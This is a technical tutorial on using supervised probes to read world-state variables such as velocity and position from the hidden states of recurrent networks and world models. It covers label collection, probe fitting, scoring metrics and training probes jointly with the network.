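# Supervised probes for world-state variables in recurrent neural networks

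## Hidden states, world-state variables and probes

A recurrent neural network processes a sequence one step at a time and carries a vector of numbers, its hidden state, from each step to the next. When such a network steers a robot or plays a video game, its hidden state often contains facts about the surroundings, such as where the agent is, how fast it is moving, or which way a corridor turned some time ago. Training, rather than an engineer, determines how the vector encodes these facts, and the raw numbers look like noise to a person. A supervised probe is a small model that takes the hidden state as input and outputs one named quantity, such as speed in metres per second. It is trained on examples in which somebody has recorded the true value of that quantity. The quantity is called a world-state variable, and its recorded true value at one time step is called a label.

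Named variables help with debugging, monitoring and writing safety rules. An engineer whose robot keeps clipping corners would like to know whether the network encoded the wall's position incorrectly, or encoded it correctly and turned the robot too early anyway. An operator can watch a speed reading while the robot works, but not five hundred unlabelled activations. A safety rule such as "Stay below one metre per second when a person is within two metres" refers to speed and distance, and there is no obvious way to write it in terms of individual hidden units.

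### The recurrent update

At each time step t the network computes

h_t = f(h_{t-1}, x_t)

where x_t is the new input, h_{t-1} is the hidden state from the step before, and f is a function with learned weights that stay the same at every step. Chung, Gulcehre and colleagues (2014), in *Empirical Evaluation of Gated Recurrent Neural Networks on Sequence Modeling*, give the traditional form: multiply the input and the old hidden state by one weight matrix each, add the results, and squash every entry through a bounded function such as the hyperbolic tangent, so that h_t = tanh(W x_t + U h_{t-1}). Because h_{t-1} depends on x_{t-1}, and so on backwards, something that appeared forty steps ago can still leave a trace in h_t. In practice it often doesn't. The simple network overwrites its whole vector at every step, and the error signal that could teach it to preserve old information tends to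 shrink towards zero on its way back through many steps.

The long short-term memory network, or LSTM, adds a second vector, the cell state c_t, and a set of gates. A gate is a number between 0 and 1, which the network computes afresh at each step and multiplies into a signal to let more or less of it through:

c_t = (forget gate) × c_{t-1} + (input gate) × (new content)

h_t = (output gate) × tanh(c_t)

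An LSTM cell keeps a value almost unchanged for as long as its forget gate stays near 1 and its input gate stays near 0. The gated recurrent unit, or GRU, is simpler and gets a similar effect without a separate cell. It blends its previous state directly with new content: h_t = (1 − u_t) × h_{t-1} + u_t × (new content), where u_t is its update gate. Chung and colleagues found both clearly better than the simple network on raw speech but could not determine which of the two was better. They also point out that a GRU exposes its entire memory at every step, while an LSTM's output gate can hold back part of the cell state. A probe that reads only an LSTM's h_t may therefore miss a fact stored in c_t.

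The LSTM and the GRU are both still in use. *VIGOR-MPC* (2026), a paper on vision-guided control, uses a recurrent network because relevant facts about the environment may no longer be visible at the current step, and names these two as the usual variants.

The recurrent state-space model, or RSSM, is a recurrent network built for a different job. It is a world model: it predicts what will happen next under given actions. Hafner, Lillicrap and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Latent Dynamics for Planning from Pixels*, introduced it, and the Dreamer family of agents runs on it. Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2023), in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models*, write its core as follows, with a for the action and z for a vector that the model draws at random from a learned distribution:

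h_t = f(h_{t-1}, z_{t-1}, a_{t-1})

z_t ~ q(z_t | h_t, x_t) when an observation x_t arrives

ẑ_t ~ p(ẑ_t | h_t) when none does

The function f is typically an LSTM or a GRU, as *TransDreamer* (2022) notes, so the novelty is in the sampled part. The 2018 paper explains why the model needs both parts. A purely deterministic network predicts only one future, and a planner searching for rewarding actions easily exploits the errors in that prediction. A purely random state has trouble carrying information across several steps because each step adds fresh noise. The pair (h_t, z_t) makes up the latent state, from which further networks predict the reward and reconstruct the camera image. Repeatedly feeding the model its own ẑ_t in place of an encoded observation produces an imagined rollout, a stretch of predicted future with no new observations. *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* (Oh,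 2026) presents the same components as the generic design for a world model.

In those RSSM equations, the vector h_t depends on observations only up to step t − 1, and the current image enters through z_t. A probe on h_t alone therefore reads a prediction of the current state, while a probe on h_t and z_t together reads an estimate that also uses the current image.

### What one frame leaves out

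A single camera frame shows a ball's position but not its velocity. Velocity is roughly (p_t − p_{t-1})/Δt, where p_t is the position at time t, so a network that receives one frame at a time can act on velocity only if its previous hidden state, h_{t-1}, retains some information about the earlier position.

Hausknecht and Stone (2015), in *Deep Recurrent Q-Learning for Partially Observable MDPs*, tested a recurrent agent on the video game Pong. The standard agent at the time received the last four frames together, so it could infer motion from its input. They instead supplied one frame per step, added an LSTM layer to the network, and blanked each frame with probability one half. The agent still played well, and individual LSTM units responded to events such as the ball bouncing off a paddle or the player missing it.

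In *Memory-based control with recurrent neural networks*, Heess, Hunt and colleagues (2015) trained agents to swing a pole upright by moving the cart beneath it. The agents received only the pole's angle and the cart's position. They were not given any velocities, or told the pole's length, which changed from episode to episode. An LSTM agent solved the task every time, while a feedforward agent, which has no memory, failed entirely. A feedforward agent that was given the velocities solved the task only partly, because it still could not work out the pole's length. The task therefore hid both the velocities, which can be recovered from a couple of frames, and the pole's length, which can be recovered only by observing how the pole responds to pushes.

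Success of this sort implies that the recurrent network carries enough information to determine velocity, but it doesn't show how the network represents that information. The network could store the velocity itself, or it could store the previous position, which a later layer would subtract from the current one.

The general name for the situation is partial observability: the environment has a true state, and the agent receives observations that reveal only part of it. What the agent has to go on is its history, meaning all observations and actions so far. The belief is the probability distribution over possible true states given that history, which is to say everything that anyone could infer from it. It obeys a recursion:

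b_t(s′) ∝ P(x_t | s′) × Σ_s P(s′ | s, a_{t-1}) × b_{t-1}(s)

The update starts from the old belief on the right, moves each possible state s forward under the last action, weights each resulting state s′ by the probability of the received observation given s′, and rescales the results to sum to one.

The belief update has the same form as the recurrent update, since both combine an old summary with a new input to produce a new summary. In *Recurrent networks, hidden states and beliefs in partially observable environments*, Lambrechts, Bolland and Ernst (2022) tested whether hidden states also carry information about the belief. They trained recurrent networks only to predict future reward, then estimated the mutual information between hidden state and belief, which measures how many bits of information one provides about the other. In one test, the agent learns at the start of a long corridor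 which way to turn at the far end. The belief contains at most about 6.67 bits (102 equally frequent states). The best networks reached around 6.5 bits of mutual information, and no network with less than 5 earned the maximum return.

The experiments also included variables with no bearing on reward. The hidden state's information about these fell during training, but not to zero. With four irrelevant variables, the hidden state still held more bits about them than about the relevant ones, because there was so much more to know about them. An agent can play perfectly while its hidden state holds a lot of irrelevant information. An RSSM probably holds more, since it is trained to reconstruct the whole image.

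The belief puts a floor under a probe's error as well. A label records the true value y_t, but the hidden state comes from the history and can't contain more about y_t than the history supports. For a probe g under squared error,

E[(y_t − g(h_t))²] ≥ E[Var(y_t | history)]

If fog covers the ball, no probe will recover its exact position, so a poor score in fog is not evidence that the network tracks the ball badly.

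### The probe and its ancestors

A probe is a function g that maps the hidden state to an estimate of the label, ŷ_t = g(h_t). Researchers run the network, record pairs of hidden states and labels, fit g to predict the labels from the hidden states, and test it on held-out episodes. The most common choice is a linear g, which for a continuous variable is g(h) = w·h + b, a weighted sum of activations plus a constant.

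The term "probe" comes from Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*. They worked with image classifiers, which are not recurrent, and fitted a separate linear classifier to the activations of each layer. They compared these probes to thermometers and insisted that measuring must not influence the network. They intended the probes for debugging and for monitoring training. In ResNet-50, an image network, the probes' error fell from 99% at the input to 31% at the last layer they probed.

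A later layer can't contain more information about a picture than the picture itself does, but the format of that information improves with depth. Alain and Bengio illustrate this by comparing a photograph of a lion with a dump of raw bytes. A person could recognize the danger in time to act only from the photograph. A probe's score therefore always depends partly on the probe, since a strong enough one could find the lion in the pixels, and its success would then reveal very little about the network.

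In their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) trace the study of recurrent networks' hidden states from Elman, who in 1991 plotted how the hidden state of a small network changed as it read a sentence, to researchers who in the mid-2010s inspected single units by hand and found some that tracked quotation marks or line length. In *Visualisation and 'Diagnostic Classifiers' Reveal how Recurrent and Recursive Neural Networks Process Hierarchical Structure*, Hupkes, Veldhoen and Zuidema (2017) argued that inspection by eye misses anything encoded across several units. Working with networks that read arithmetic expressions, they wrote down the value a hypothesised variable should take at every step and trained a "diagnostic classifier" to predict that sequence from the hidden states. They kept the classifier linear so that it would read out a result already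 in the hidden states rather than compute the result itself.

In *Do Transformer Interpretability Methods Transfer to RNNs?*, Paulo, Marshall and Belrose (2025) found that linear probes worked roughly as well on Mamba, a recent recurrent language model, as on a comparable transformer. However, their probes read the activations that pass between layers, not the recurrent state.

Neuroscientists had meanwhile been using much the same method to study brains. They record neural activity while an animal or a person sees, moves or chooses, and train a decoder to recover the stimulus or the location from the recording. They often choose a linear decoder because it approximates how the next stage of processing could plausibly extract the information, and this reason also applies to artificial networks.

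### Decodable, represented, used

Hupkes and colleagues took a probe's high accuracy as a sign that the network computes the information the probe predicts. This common inference conflates three claims that need different evidence.

A variable is decodable if some probe of a specified type can predict its label on data the probe wasn't trained on. This means that the hidden state correlates with the variable, in a format the probe can use. Decodability is the only one of the three claims that a probe's score supports directly.

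It is harder to determine whether the network represents the variable, partly because people disagree about what "represents" means. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026) sorts the ways philosophers, neuroscientists and computer scientists use the word by how much each requires. In the loosest sense, any state that carries information about a thing represents it, so a heart rate represents excitement. A stricter sense also requires that the information bear on the agent's goals, be in a format the rest of the system could read, or both. Linear decoding is the standard evidence for representation in this sense. The strictest sense requires that the system actually use the information.

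The loosest usage leaves out how the agent interprets the information it carries, as their example of prism glasses shows. Someone who puts on glasses that flip the visual image will reach to the wrong side, even though their visual system carries exactly as much information about where things are as before. A probe trained on that visual system with true positions as labels would learn the flip and report the right position while the person kept reaching to the wrong side. An accurate probe can therefore still mislead us about what the agent takes the world to be.

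*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) says that activations represent a property only if they correlate with it, the model uses that information for its task, and the activations can misrepresent the property. *Representation in large language models* (2025) discusses similar criteria that Harding proposed in 2023, but rejects the one about misrepresentation, arguing that neither representation nor misrepresentation explains anything by itself. For recurrent agents, it seems most useful to treat "represents" as a stronger claim than that a probe can decode the variable, but a weaker one than that the network uses it. A hidden state then represents velocity if it stands for velocity, rather than for something that merely correlated with velocity in the training data, and does so in a form that later layers could use.

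The claim that the network uses the variable is causal. It means that if we changed only what the hidden state encodes about velocity, the actions would change to match. Baker and colleagues say outright that linear decoding cannot establish this. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, calls it a general problem for probing that it relies on information rather than use, and adds that interventions sometimes help to address this. The experiments of Lambrechts and colleagues illustrate the problem, because the hidden state held many bits of information about variables that an optimal player has no reason to use.

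If a linear probe finds nothing, the information may still be present in a form that the probe can't read. Similarly, the retina carries information about an object's identity in a form that the brain needs several more stages of processing to untangle. Neuroscience has dealt with these problems of inference for longer and still faces them. *Clarifying the conceptual dimensions of representation in neuroscience* (2024) distinguishes four relations between features of the world, neural responses and downstream effects, and observes that few studies supply evidence for all four.

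Whether it matters that the network uses a decoded variable depends on what the reading is for. An operator who wants a second speedometer needs only a decodable speed, as long as the reading stays accurate in conditions that the training data didn't cover. An engineer who wants to explain why a robot clipped a corner also needs to know whether the variable affects the robot's behavior. The explanation "It turned early because it had the wall in the wrong place" is true only if the wall's position in the hidden state drives the steering.

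## Collecting labels and fitting a probe to a frozen network

The smallest network from which a probe can read speed has two hidden units. Suppose an agent moves along a line and receives its position x_t, in metres, every 0.1 seconds. Let its recurrent update be

h_t = A h_{t-1} + B x_t, where A has rows (0, 0) and (1, 0), and B = (1, 0)

The first unit stores the new position and the second stores the first unit's previous value, so h_t = (x_t, x_{t-1}) from the second step on. A linear probe with weights w = (10, −10) and no constant therefore computes the velocity, (x_t − x_{t-1})/0.1. For h = (1.00, 0.97), it gives 10.0 − 9.7 = 0.3 metres per second.

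In general, a probe cannot recover velocity from the current observation x_t alone. An agent that arrived at 1.00 from 1.03 has a velocity of −0.3, but it produces the same observation as an agent at 1.00 with a velocity of +0.3. Any function of x_t returns the same number for both. If the two cases are equally common, the best guess under squared error is zero, which is wrong by 0.3 every time. The exception is an environment where position determines speed, such as one with a tram that always passes the same corner at the same speed.

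In this example, someone who didn't know the recurrence could still find the weights from labels at two time steps. If h = (1.00, 0.97) has the label 0.3 and h = (0.50, 0.52) has the label −0.2, the only weights that satisfy both equations are (10, −10). The fit works equally well on a network that stores the position and the latest change in position, (x_t, x_t − x_{t-1}), where the weights are (0, 10). A linear probe therefore can't distinguish the two kinds of storage.

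### Running the network and recording the truth

To probe a real network, researchers freeze its weights and record hidden states and labels over many episodes. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026), in *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, describe a protocol worth copying. They probed the recurrent world model DreamerV3 and two non-recurrent world models on three simulated tasks: swinging up a pendulum, swinging up a pole by moving the cart beneath it, and reaching for a target with a two-jointed arm. For each task, they recorded 1,000 episodes of 100 steps, saving the simulator state, action, reward and camera image.

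For their main dataset, they drew the actions from an Ornstein–Uhlenbeck process, in which each action is the previous one pulled partway back to zero, plus fresh noise. They also added high-energy bursts and started the episodes from widely spread positions. They did not let a trained controller choose the actions because a good controller soon has the pole upright and keeps it there, so its recordings contain many upright poles and few fast swings. In use, however, a network encounters the states that its own controller produces, so they also recorded every model under its own controller and repeated the main analyses on those episodes.

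The labels have to come from the environment's true state, not from the agent's input. *Interruption-Aware Recurrent Reinforcement Learning for UAS Navigation Under Temporary Overrides* (Conrad, Panda and colleagues, 2026) trains an LSTM policy to steer a simulated drone past other aircraft. The drone's input includes the direction of its destination for five steps, then omits it for the next 40. Labels copied from that input would be missing for those 40 steps, when memory matters. On a physical robot, the true state has to be measured with a separate sensor, such as a motion-capture system, and any measurement error carries over into the labels.

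Some labels can be assigned only after an episode has ended. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) probed a recurrent agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets. One of their labels gives, for each square of the board, the direction from which the agent will next step onto it, or NEVER if it won't step there again. Imagined rollouts are also hard to label, because no simulator runs alongside them. In *STARWM*, Zhang, Wurzberger and colleagues (2026) used an environment in which a shape changes its colour, form and size by fixed rules under four actions. They labelled each rollout by taking the recorded labels at its start and applying the rules to the imagined actions.

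### Matching hidden states to labels

Each hidden state needs the label from the right time step, and it is easy to be off by one. The drone in Conrad and colleagues' simulation flies at 1.5 metres per second with steps of 0.1 seconds, so an error of one step moves every position label by 15 centimetres. This error may not show in the probe's score, because if the hidden state also encodes velocity, the probe can learn to correct for the extra tenth of a second of motion.

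The right moment to record a network's state depends on its architecture. An RSSM computes h_t before it receives the current observation and z_t afterward. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider log both parts of DreamerV3's latent state after the observation has arrived. For the sampled part, they keep the probabilities from which the model draws z_t rather than the draw itself, which removes one source of noise. Bush and colleagues' agent updates its memory three times per time step, and they log the LSTM cell state after the third update. *ALER* (2026), which probes a recurrent agent with an added external memory, records that memory both before and after each write. Any of these choices can be sensible, but a probe's score is hard to interpret unless the paper reports which one was used.

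The probe's measured error also depends on how the label is defined. Simulators usually give the velocity at an instant, whereas the two-position probe computes an average over the last tenth of a second. For an agent that accelerates at 2 metres per second squared, the two differ by 0.1 metres per second even when the probe and network work correctly. If the hidden state starts at zero, then h = (1.00, 0) at the first step of an episode, and the probe outputs a velocity of 10 metres per second for a stationary agent. It is best to drop such steps or score them separately.

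Researchers can also shift the labels in time on purpose. Conrad and colleagues paired each hidden state with values from 10 and 30 steps earlier, to test what the network retains about the past, and with values from 10 and 30 steps later, to test what a probe can predict from the hidden state.

### Splitting by episode and standardising

Steps 0.1 seconds apart are nearly identical. If we assign steps to the training and test sets at random, almost every test step has a near-identical step in the training set, and a flexible probe can score well by recognising the match. Assigning whole episodes to one set or the other avoids this problem. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider train on 80% of episodes and test on the other 20%. *ALER* splits its episodes 75 to 25, and Conrad and colleagues fit on 250 random seeds and test on 250 others. Bush and colleagues go further and test on puzzles from a separate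 collection.

Zhang and colleagues split their data 70/30 and stratify by label, so each class has the same share of both sets. Stratifying alone doesn't prevent neighbouring steps from landing in different sets. That risk is smaller than usual in their main environment, which redraws the shape's position and the background at every step.

When episodes are scarce, cross-validation makes better use of them. *MotionMEM* (2026), a paper on robot policies built from vision-language models, divides the episodes into five groups and predicts each group with a probe fitted on the other four. It also weights each time step by one over the length of its episode. Without these weights, long episodes dominate the fit and the score, and in many tasks those are the ones where the agent got stuck.

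Hidden units differ in scale, so most protocols standardise them by subtracting each unit's mean and dividing by its standard deviation. Both numbers should come from the training episodes alone, or information about the test set leaks into the probe. As *Probing Visual Concepts in Lightweight Vision-Language Models for Automated Driving* (2026) points out, standardising cannot change whether a linear probe with a constant term can separate two classes, since the probe's weights and constant can compensate. Standardising does make the fitting more stable, and it changes the fitted probe if the fit penalises large weights.

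### Fitting the probe

Ridge regression, the usual choice for a continuous variable, includes such a penalty. It picks the weights w and the constant b that minimise

Σ_i (y_i − w·h_i − b)² + λ‖w‖²

where i runs over the training steps and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Subtract the training means from the hidden states and labels, stack the hidden states as the rows of a matrix H and the labels in a vector y, and set the derivative to zero. The solution is

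w = (HᵀH + λI)⁻¹ Hᵀy

and b is the mean label minus w times the mean hidden state. With λ = 0 this is ordinary least squares, which Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider use for their linear probe. A positive λ prevents the weights from exploding when several hidden units carry nearly the same signal.

Sometimes, though, the variable lies precisely in the small difference between two similar signals. The two-unit network is such a case. Suppose positions have a standard deviation of 1 metre and velocities one of 0.3 metres per second, both around zero. Then x_t and x_{t-1} are almost equal, and the probe needs large weights of opposite sign to bring out their difference, which is what the penalty discourages. For n training steps, the closed form gives the correct weights multiplied by

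s² / (s² + λ/n)

where s² is the variance of (x_t − x_{t-1})/√2, here 0.00045. With 1,000 steps and λ = 10 (the value in *ALER*, though for other data) the factor is 0.04. The probe then reports 0.013 metres per second when the truth is 0.3, although the hidden state determines the velocity exactly. With 100,000 steps and the same λ the factor rises to 0.82.

A badly chosen penalty can therefore make the probe miss information that the network encodes. *MotionMEM* sensibly chooses λ by a further round of cross-validation within the training episodes. Before fitting, it also reduces the activations to their first 64 principal components, the directions along which they vary most. This makes the fit more stable but can also discard information the probe needs. In the two-unit network, the first principal component is the sum of the two positions, and keeping only that component would remove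 the velocity.

For a variable with two values, such as whether a door is open, a logistic probe turns the weighted sum into a probability:

P(y = 1 | h) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w·h + b)))

A softmax probe does the same for several classes, with one weight vector per class:

P(y = k | h) = exp(w_k·h + b_k) / Σ_j exp(w_j·h + b_j)

Both count as linear probes because the hidden state enters only through weighted sums. The fit minimises −Σ_i log P(y_i | h_i), the total negative log-probability of the true labels. This has no closed-form solution, so researchers use gradient descent. The probes can be tiny. Bush and colleagues use 160 weights to read 32 activations for each Sokoban square and choose among five classes. *ALER* and *MotionMEM* instead fit classes by ridge regression. *MotionMEM* fits one regression per class, with labels of 1 or 0, and predicts the class with the largest output. Ridge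 regression has a closed-form solution, but its outputs are not probabilities.

Zhao, Eberhard and colleagues (2026), in *Why Linear Recurrent Memory Works in Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning*, constructed a linear recurrence for environments with a finite set of states and deterministic transitions. Applying a softmax to its hidden state gives the belief over possible true states, so a softmax probe on that network could output the belief exactly.

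A small multilayer probe puts nonlinear layers between the hidden state and the estimate:

g(h) = w_3·ReLU(W_2 ReLU(W_1 h + b_1) + b_2) + b_3

where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider use 128 and 64 units in the two inner layers and fit a separate probe for each coordinate of the simulator's state. They set aside a tenth of the training data and stop once the error on it has failed to improve for 20 passes, or after 300 passes at most. On DreamerV3's latent state of 1,536 numbers, such a probe has about 205,000 adjustable numbers, against 1,537 for a linear one.

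Each network needs its own probe, because training runs that start from different random weights arrange the hidden units differently.

### Coding the target

A variable can be easy or hard to decode depending on how its labels represent it. Angles are the standard example. Headings of 359° and 1° are neighbours, but their labels lie at opposite ends of the scale, and a probe that can't distinguish them will predict their average, 180°. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider instead train one probe for the cosine of the angle and another for the sine, then recover the angle with the two-argument arctangent, θ̂ = atan2(ŝ, ĉ). They measure the error along the shorter arc of the circle, so that 359° and 1° differ by 2°.

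Positions need a frame of reference. A map-centred label gives an object's coordinates in the room, while a self-centred label gives its place relative to the agent, such as two metres ahead and one to the left. For an agent at p with heading ψ and an object at q, the self-centred forward distance is

(q_1 − p_1) cos ψ + (q_2 − p_2) sin ψ

Calculating the forward distance to an object involves multiplying positions by functions of the heading, which a linear probe can't do because it only computes a weighted sum of the network's activations. A linear probe for forward distance could therefore fail even if the network encodes p, q and the cosine and sine of the heading ψ in perfectly linear form. It makes sense to try both the world frame and the agent's own frame before concluding that a network doesn't encode where an object is. Conrad and colleagues included both kinds of variable among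 their targets, with the drone's own position as well as its distances to other aircraft.

Another option is to divide the map into cells and treat position as a class. Mirowski, Pascanu and colleagues (2016), in *Learning to Navigate in Complex Environments*, did this for agents in three-dimensional mazes, using 50 cells for a small maze, 77 for an I-shaped maze, and 135 for a large one. A softmax probe predicted the cell from the LSTM's hidden state, and no error signal flowed back from it into the agent. The opposite arms of the I-shaped maze look nearly identical, so an agent's observations may fit two places. A cell probe can put half its probability on each, while a regression probe trained on squared error would predict the point midway between them, which is wrong in either case. However, a cell probe can't locate the agent within a cell, and plain accuracy counts the next cell as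 just as wrong as the far end of the maze.

### Scoring the probe

For continuous variables the usual score is R², computed on the test episodes:

R² = 1 − Σ(y_i − ŷ_i)² / Σ(y_i − ȳ)²

A perfect probe scores 1, one that always guesses the mean ȳ scores 0, and one that does worse than that scores below 0. Conrad and colleagues standardise each target and report one minus the mean squared error, which gives the same score when the mean and variance used to standardise are those of the test data.

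R² depends on how much the variable varies as well as on how accurate the probe is. A typical error of 0.1 metres per second gives an R² of 0.99 if speeds have a standard deviation of 1, and an R² of 0 if they have a standard deviation of 0.1. An operator enforcing a speed limit will learn more from the mean absolute error, (1/n) Σ|y_i − ŷ_i|, which is in the variable's own units. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider leave their targets unstandardised so they can report errors in degrees, centimetres and metres per second. They also divide each error by that of a control probe trained on shuffled labels, so readers can compare errors across variables.

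Some papers report Pearson's correlation between the probe's readings and the true values, but this measure ignores scale and offset. The over-penalised velocity probe, which reads 0.013 instead of 0.3, has a correlation of exactly 1 but an R² of about 0.08.

For classes, plain accuracy misleads when one class is common. On most Sokoban boards there are many squares that the agent never steps on again, so a probe can do well by answering NEVER nearly everywhere. Bush and colleagues use macro F1 instead. For each class, precision is the share of the probe's answers of that class that are right, recall is the share of the class's true cases that the probe finds, and

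F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Macro F1 is the plain average of the F1 scores for each class, so a rare class counts as much as a common one. One of their comparison probes received only the square's entry in the raw board. It scored an F1 of 0.90 for NEVER, 0.23 for RIGHT and zero for UP, DOWN and LEFT, giving a macro F1 of 0.23. If the four directions are about equally common, the precision and recall figures imply that this probe labelled roughly 81% of squares correctly, even though it had learned almost nothing about where the agent would go.

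### Linear or nonlinear

A linear probe that succeeds on held-out episodes shows that a weighted sum of hidden units tracks the variable. In Mirowski and colleagues' agents, the layers that compute action preferences and estimate future reward are also linear, so they could use the variable directly.

When a nonlinear probe succeeds but a linear one fails, the information is present in a form that would take further computation to extract. Suppose a network stores speed in one unit and heading in another. Eastward velocity is the speed times the cosine of the heading. No weighted sum of the two units can produce this product, but a small multilayer probe can approximate it. *LiND-JEPA* (2026) interprets its linear and nonlinear probes this way, though its world model is not recurrent. A recurrent network may still be able to use such a variable, since its next update is also nonlinear.

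If a linear probe and a multilayer probe score almost the same, the network's representation of the variable is close to linear. *The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result* (2026), which reproduces another non-recurrent world model, draws this conclusion from scores of about 0.998 with a linear probe and 0.999 with a multilayer probe for an agent's position.

A strong probe may succeed by computing the variable itself, even if the network hasn't. *Does My Representation Capture X?* (2021), which presents a tool for probing language models, warns that an overly expressive probe may memorise the task, and recommends fitting a range of probes from simple to complex. Testing on new episodes can show that a probe has memorised its training data, but not that it works out the variable from other information in the hidden state.

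A probe can also add memory of its own. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider have a version of their multilayer probe that reads three consecutive latent vectors, but they use it only on a non-recurrent model whose input is itself a short window of images. It would spoil the test on a recurrent network, because a probe that receives two successive vectors can compute velocity by subtracting one position from the next, even if neither vector contains the velocity.

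When a linear probe fails, the network may still encode the information, so Conrad and colleagues suggest following up with nonlinear probes. Fitting both kinds takes little extra work once the data exist, and a negative result is much stronger when a well-tuned multilayer probe also fails.

### How many labels

Several published protocols use around 100,000 recorded steps. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider use 1,000 episodes of 100 steps per task, Zhang and colleagues use 500 episodes of 200 steps, and Bush and colleagues train on 106,600 steps from 3,000 puzzles. *ALER* uses only 128 episodes for each trained agent and setting.

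Neighbouring steps are correlated, so the number of steps overstates the amount of evidence. As a rough guide, if a variable's correlation from one step to the next is ρ, then n steps are equivalent to about n(1 − ρ)/(1 + ρ) independent ones. With ρ = 0.98, which is ordinary for a position sampled ten times a second, 100,000 steps are equivalent to about 1,000. The extreme case is a variable that stays fixed within an episode. In the pole-balancing task of Heess and colleagues, the pole's length changed only between episodes, so 128 episodes would contain 128 pole lengths, however long each one ran. A linear probe on a 512-unit hidden state has four times as many weights as there are pole lengths, and more episodes would help it far more than longer ones.

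*Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* (2026) suggests that probing a language model for a simple yes-or-no property can require few labels. Fitting one of the probes it tests only involves computing the mean activation vectors of the positive and negative examples. The probe then scores a new vector by the difference in its similarity to the two means. This could suit rare events in control, such as near-collisions, because a recording may contain only a few. But successive time steps are much less independent than separate texts, so the handful of near-collisions should come from separate episodes.

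*Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs* (2026), also on language models, emphasizes variety in the data, which probably matters for recurrent agents too. A probe trained on a million steps of slow driving won't learn how the hidden state encodes high speed, but one trained on a few hundred episodes that span the whole range of speeds might. This is a good reason to begin with random pushes and scattered starting positions.

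## Training the probe together with the network

A frozen-network probe can only read what training has already put into the hidden state. If velocity isn't there, or is there in a form that a linear probe can't use, a researcher who has velocity labels can use them earlier, while the network is still learning. The method is to add the probe's error to the network's loss:

L = L_pred + λ · (1/T) Σ_t (w·h_t + b − y_t)²

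L_pred is the network's original loss, such as its error in predicting the next observation. T is the number of time steps, and λ sets how much the probe's error counts. Gradient descent can now reduce the probe's error in two ways, by fitting w and b to the hidden state or by changing the network so that its hidden state suits the probe. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks*, point out that this is ordinary multi-task training, viewed as probing in which the network's weights can also change.

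### From the probe's error to the recurrent weights

Let e_t = w·h_t + b − y_t be the probe's error at step t. The derivative of the probe term with respect to h_t, through that step's reading, is

(2λ/T) · e_t · w

so the correction to the hidden state always lies along the probe's own weights. But training can change h_t only by changing the recurrent weights that produce it, and h_t also depends on h_{t-1}, h_{t-2} and so on. Backpropagation through time, the standard way to train recurrent networks, adds up these influences from the last step to the first:

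δ_t = ∂ℓ_t/∂h_t + (∂h_{t+1}/∂h_t)ᵀ δ_{t+1}

Here ℓ_t is step t's share of the joint loss, and δ_t measures how a small change to h_t would affect the loss at that step and all later ones. An error in the probe's velocity estimate at step 40 therefore also changes what the network learns to store at earlier steps.

Suppose the two-unit network that stores the current and previous positions is only partly trained. It holds h = (1.00, 0.98), although the previous position was really 0.97. The probe with weights (10, −10) outputs 0.2 metres per second and the label is 0.3, so the error is −0.1. With λ/T = 1, the derivative with respect to h is 2 × (−0.1) × (10, −10) = (−2, 2). Gradient descent moves against the derivative, so it raises the first unit and lowers the second. The second unit needed lowering, but the first was already correct at 1.00. It is raised anyway because a velocity label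 constrains only the difference between the two units. If the network's predictions depend on position, the gradient of L_pred will oppose this change to the first unit.

A stop-gradient blocks this path. It is a function sg(h) that returns h unchanged in the forward pass but whose derivative is defined to be zero. If the probe computes w·sg(h_t) + b, training still updates w and b, but the probe's loss no longer affects the recurrent weights, and λ only scales the probe's own updates. Alain and Bengio blocked the gradient this way and drew the connection as a diode, which lets current through in only one direction.

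A single agent can have both passive heads and heads whose errors train the network. In the maze agents of Mirowski and colleagues, the position decoder was passive, but another head predicted a coarse depth map from the top LSTM layer, and its error trained the LSTM. They added the depth head to speed up learning and were not much concerned with how accurate its maps were. Depth worked better as a training target than as an extra input.

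A passive head that learns during training has to keep adjusting as the hidden states change. In *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, Dingeto (2026) found that probes fitted at one point in the training of non-recurrent language models fell to near chance within 1,500 further steps, even though the information was still there. Freezing the finished network and fitting the probe again is a safer way to get a final score.

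### Flappy Bird through 180 distance readings

*Improving World Models Using Deep Supervision with Linear Probes* (Zahorodnii, 2025) tested the joint loss on a recurrent world model of Flappy Bird, a game in which the player makes a bird flap to keep it from falling and to guide it through the gaps between pipes. Each observation consists of 180 simulated LIDAR readings rather than an image of the screen, and each reading gives the distance to the nearest obstacle in one direction. Like a single camera frame, one set of readings doesn't show how fast the bird is rising or falling.

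Zahorodnii first trained an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then reconstructs it, to reduce the 180 readings to 8 numbers, and then froze it. At each step, an LSTM received the 8 numbers and the action, and predicted both a probability distribution over the next 8 numbers and whether the episode would end. L_pred was the negative log-probability of the true next numbers plus ten times the squared error in predicting the episode's end. Linear probes predicted the bird's height, vertical velocity and rotation from the LSTM's hidden state. The total loss was L_pred plus λ times the probes' squared error.

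The training data were 10,000 episodes from a skilled agent that acted at random on about 1% of steps. Zahorodnii tested on 2,000 episodes from the same agent and 2,000 from a policy that flapped at random on 7.5% of steps.

The prediction loss fell as λ rose from 0 to 64, although one might expect better probe readings to come with worse predictions. It fell on both training and test data, with 20 random seeds for each value. An LSTM trained with λ = 64 predicted about as well as one twice its size trained without the probes. This held after both 250 and 500 passes through the data.

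Adding the probe term can't lower the minimum of L_pred, since training on L_pred alone could in principle reach the same weights. The drop in training loss therefore means that the plain runs must have stopped short of the lowest loss the LSTM could reach, and that the probe term made better weights easier to find.

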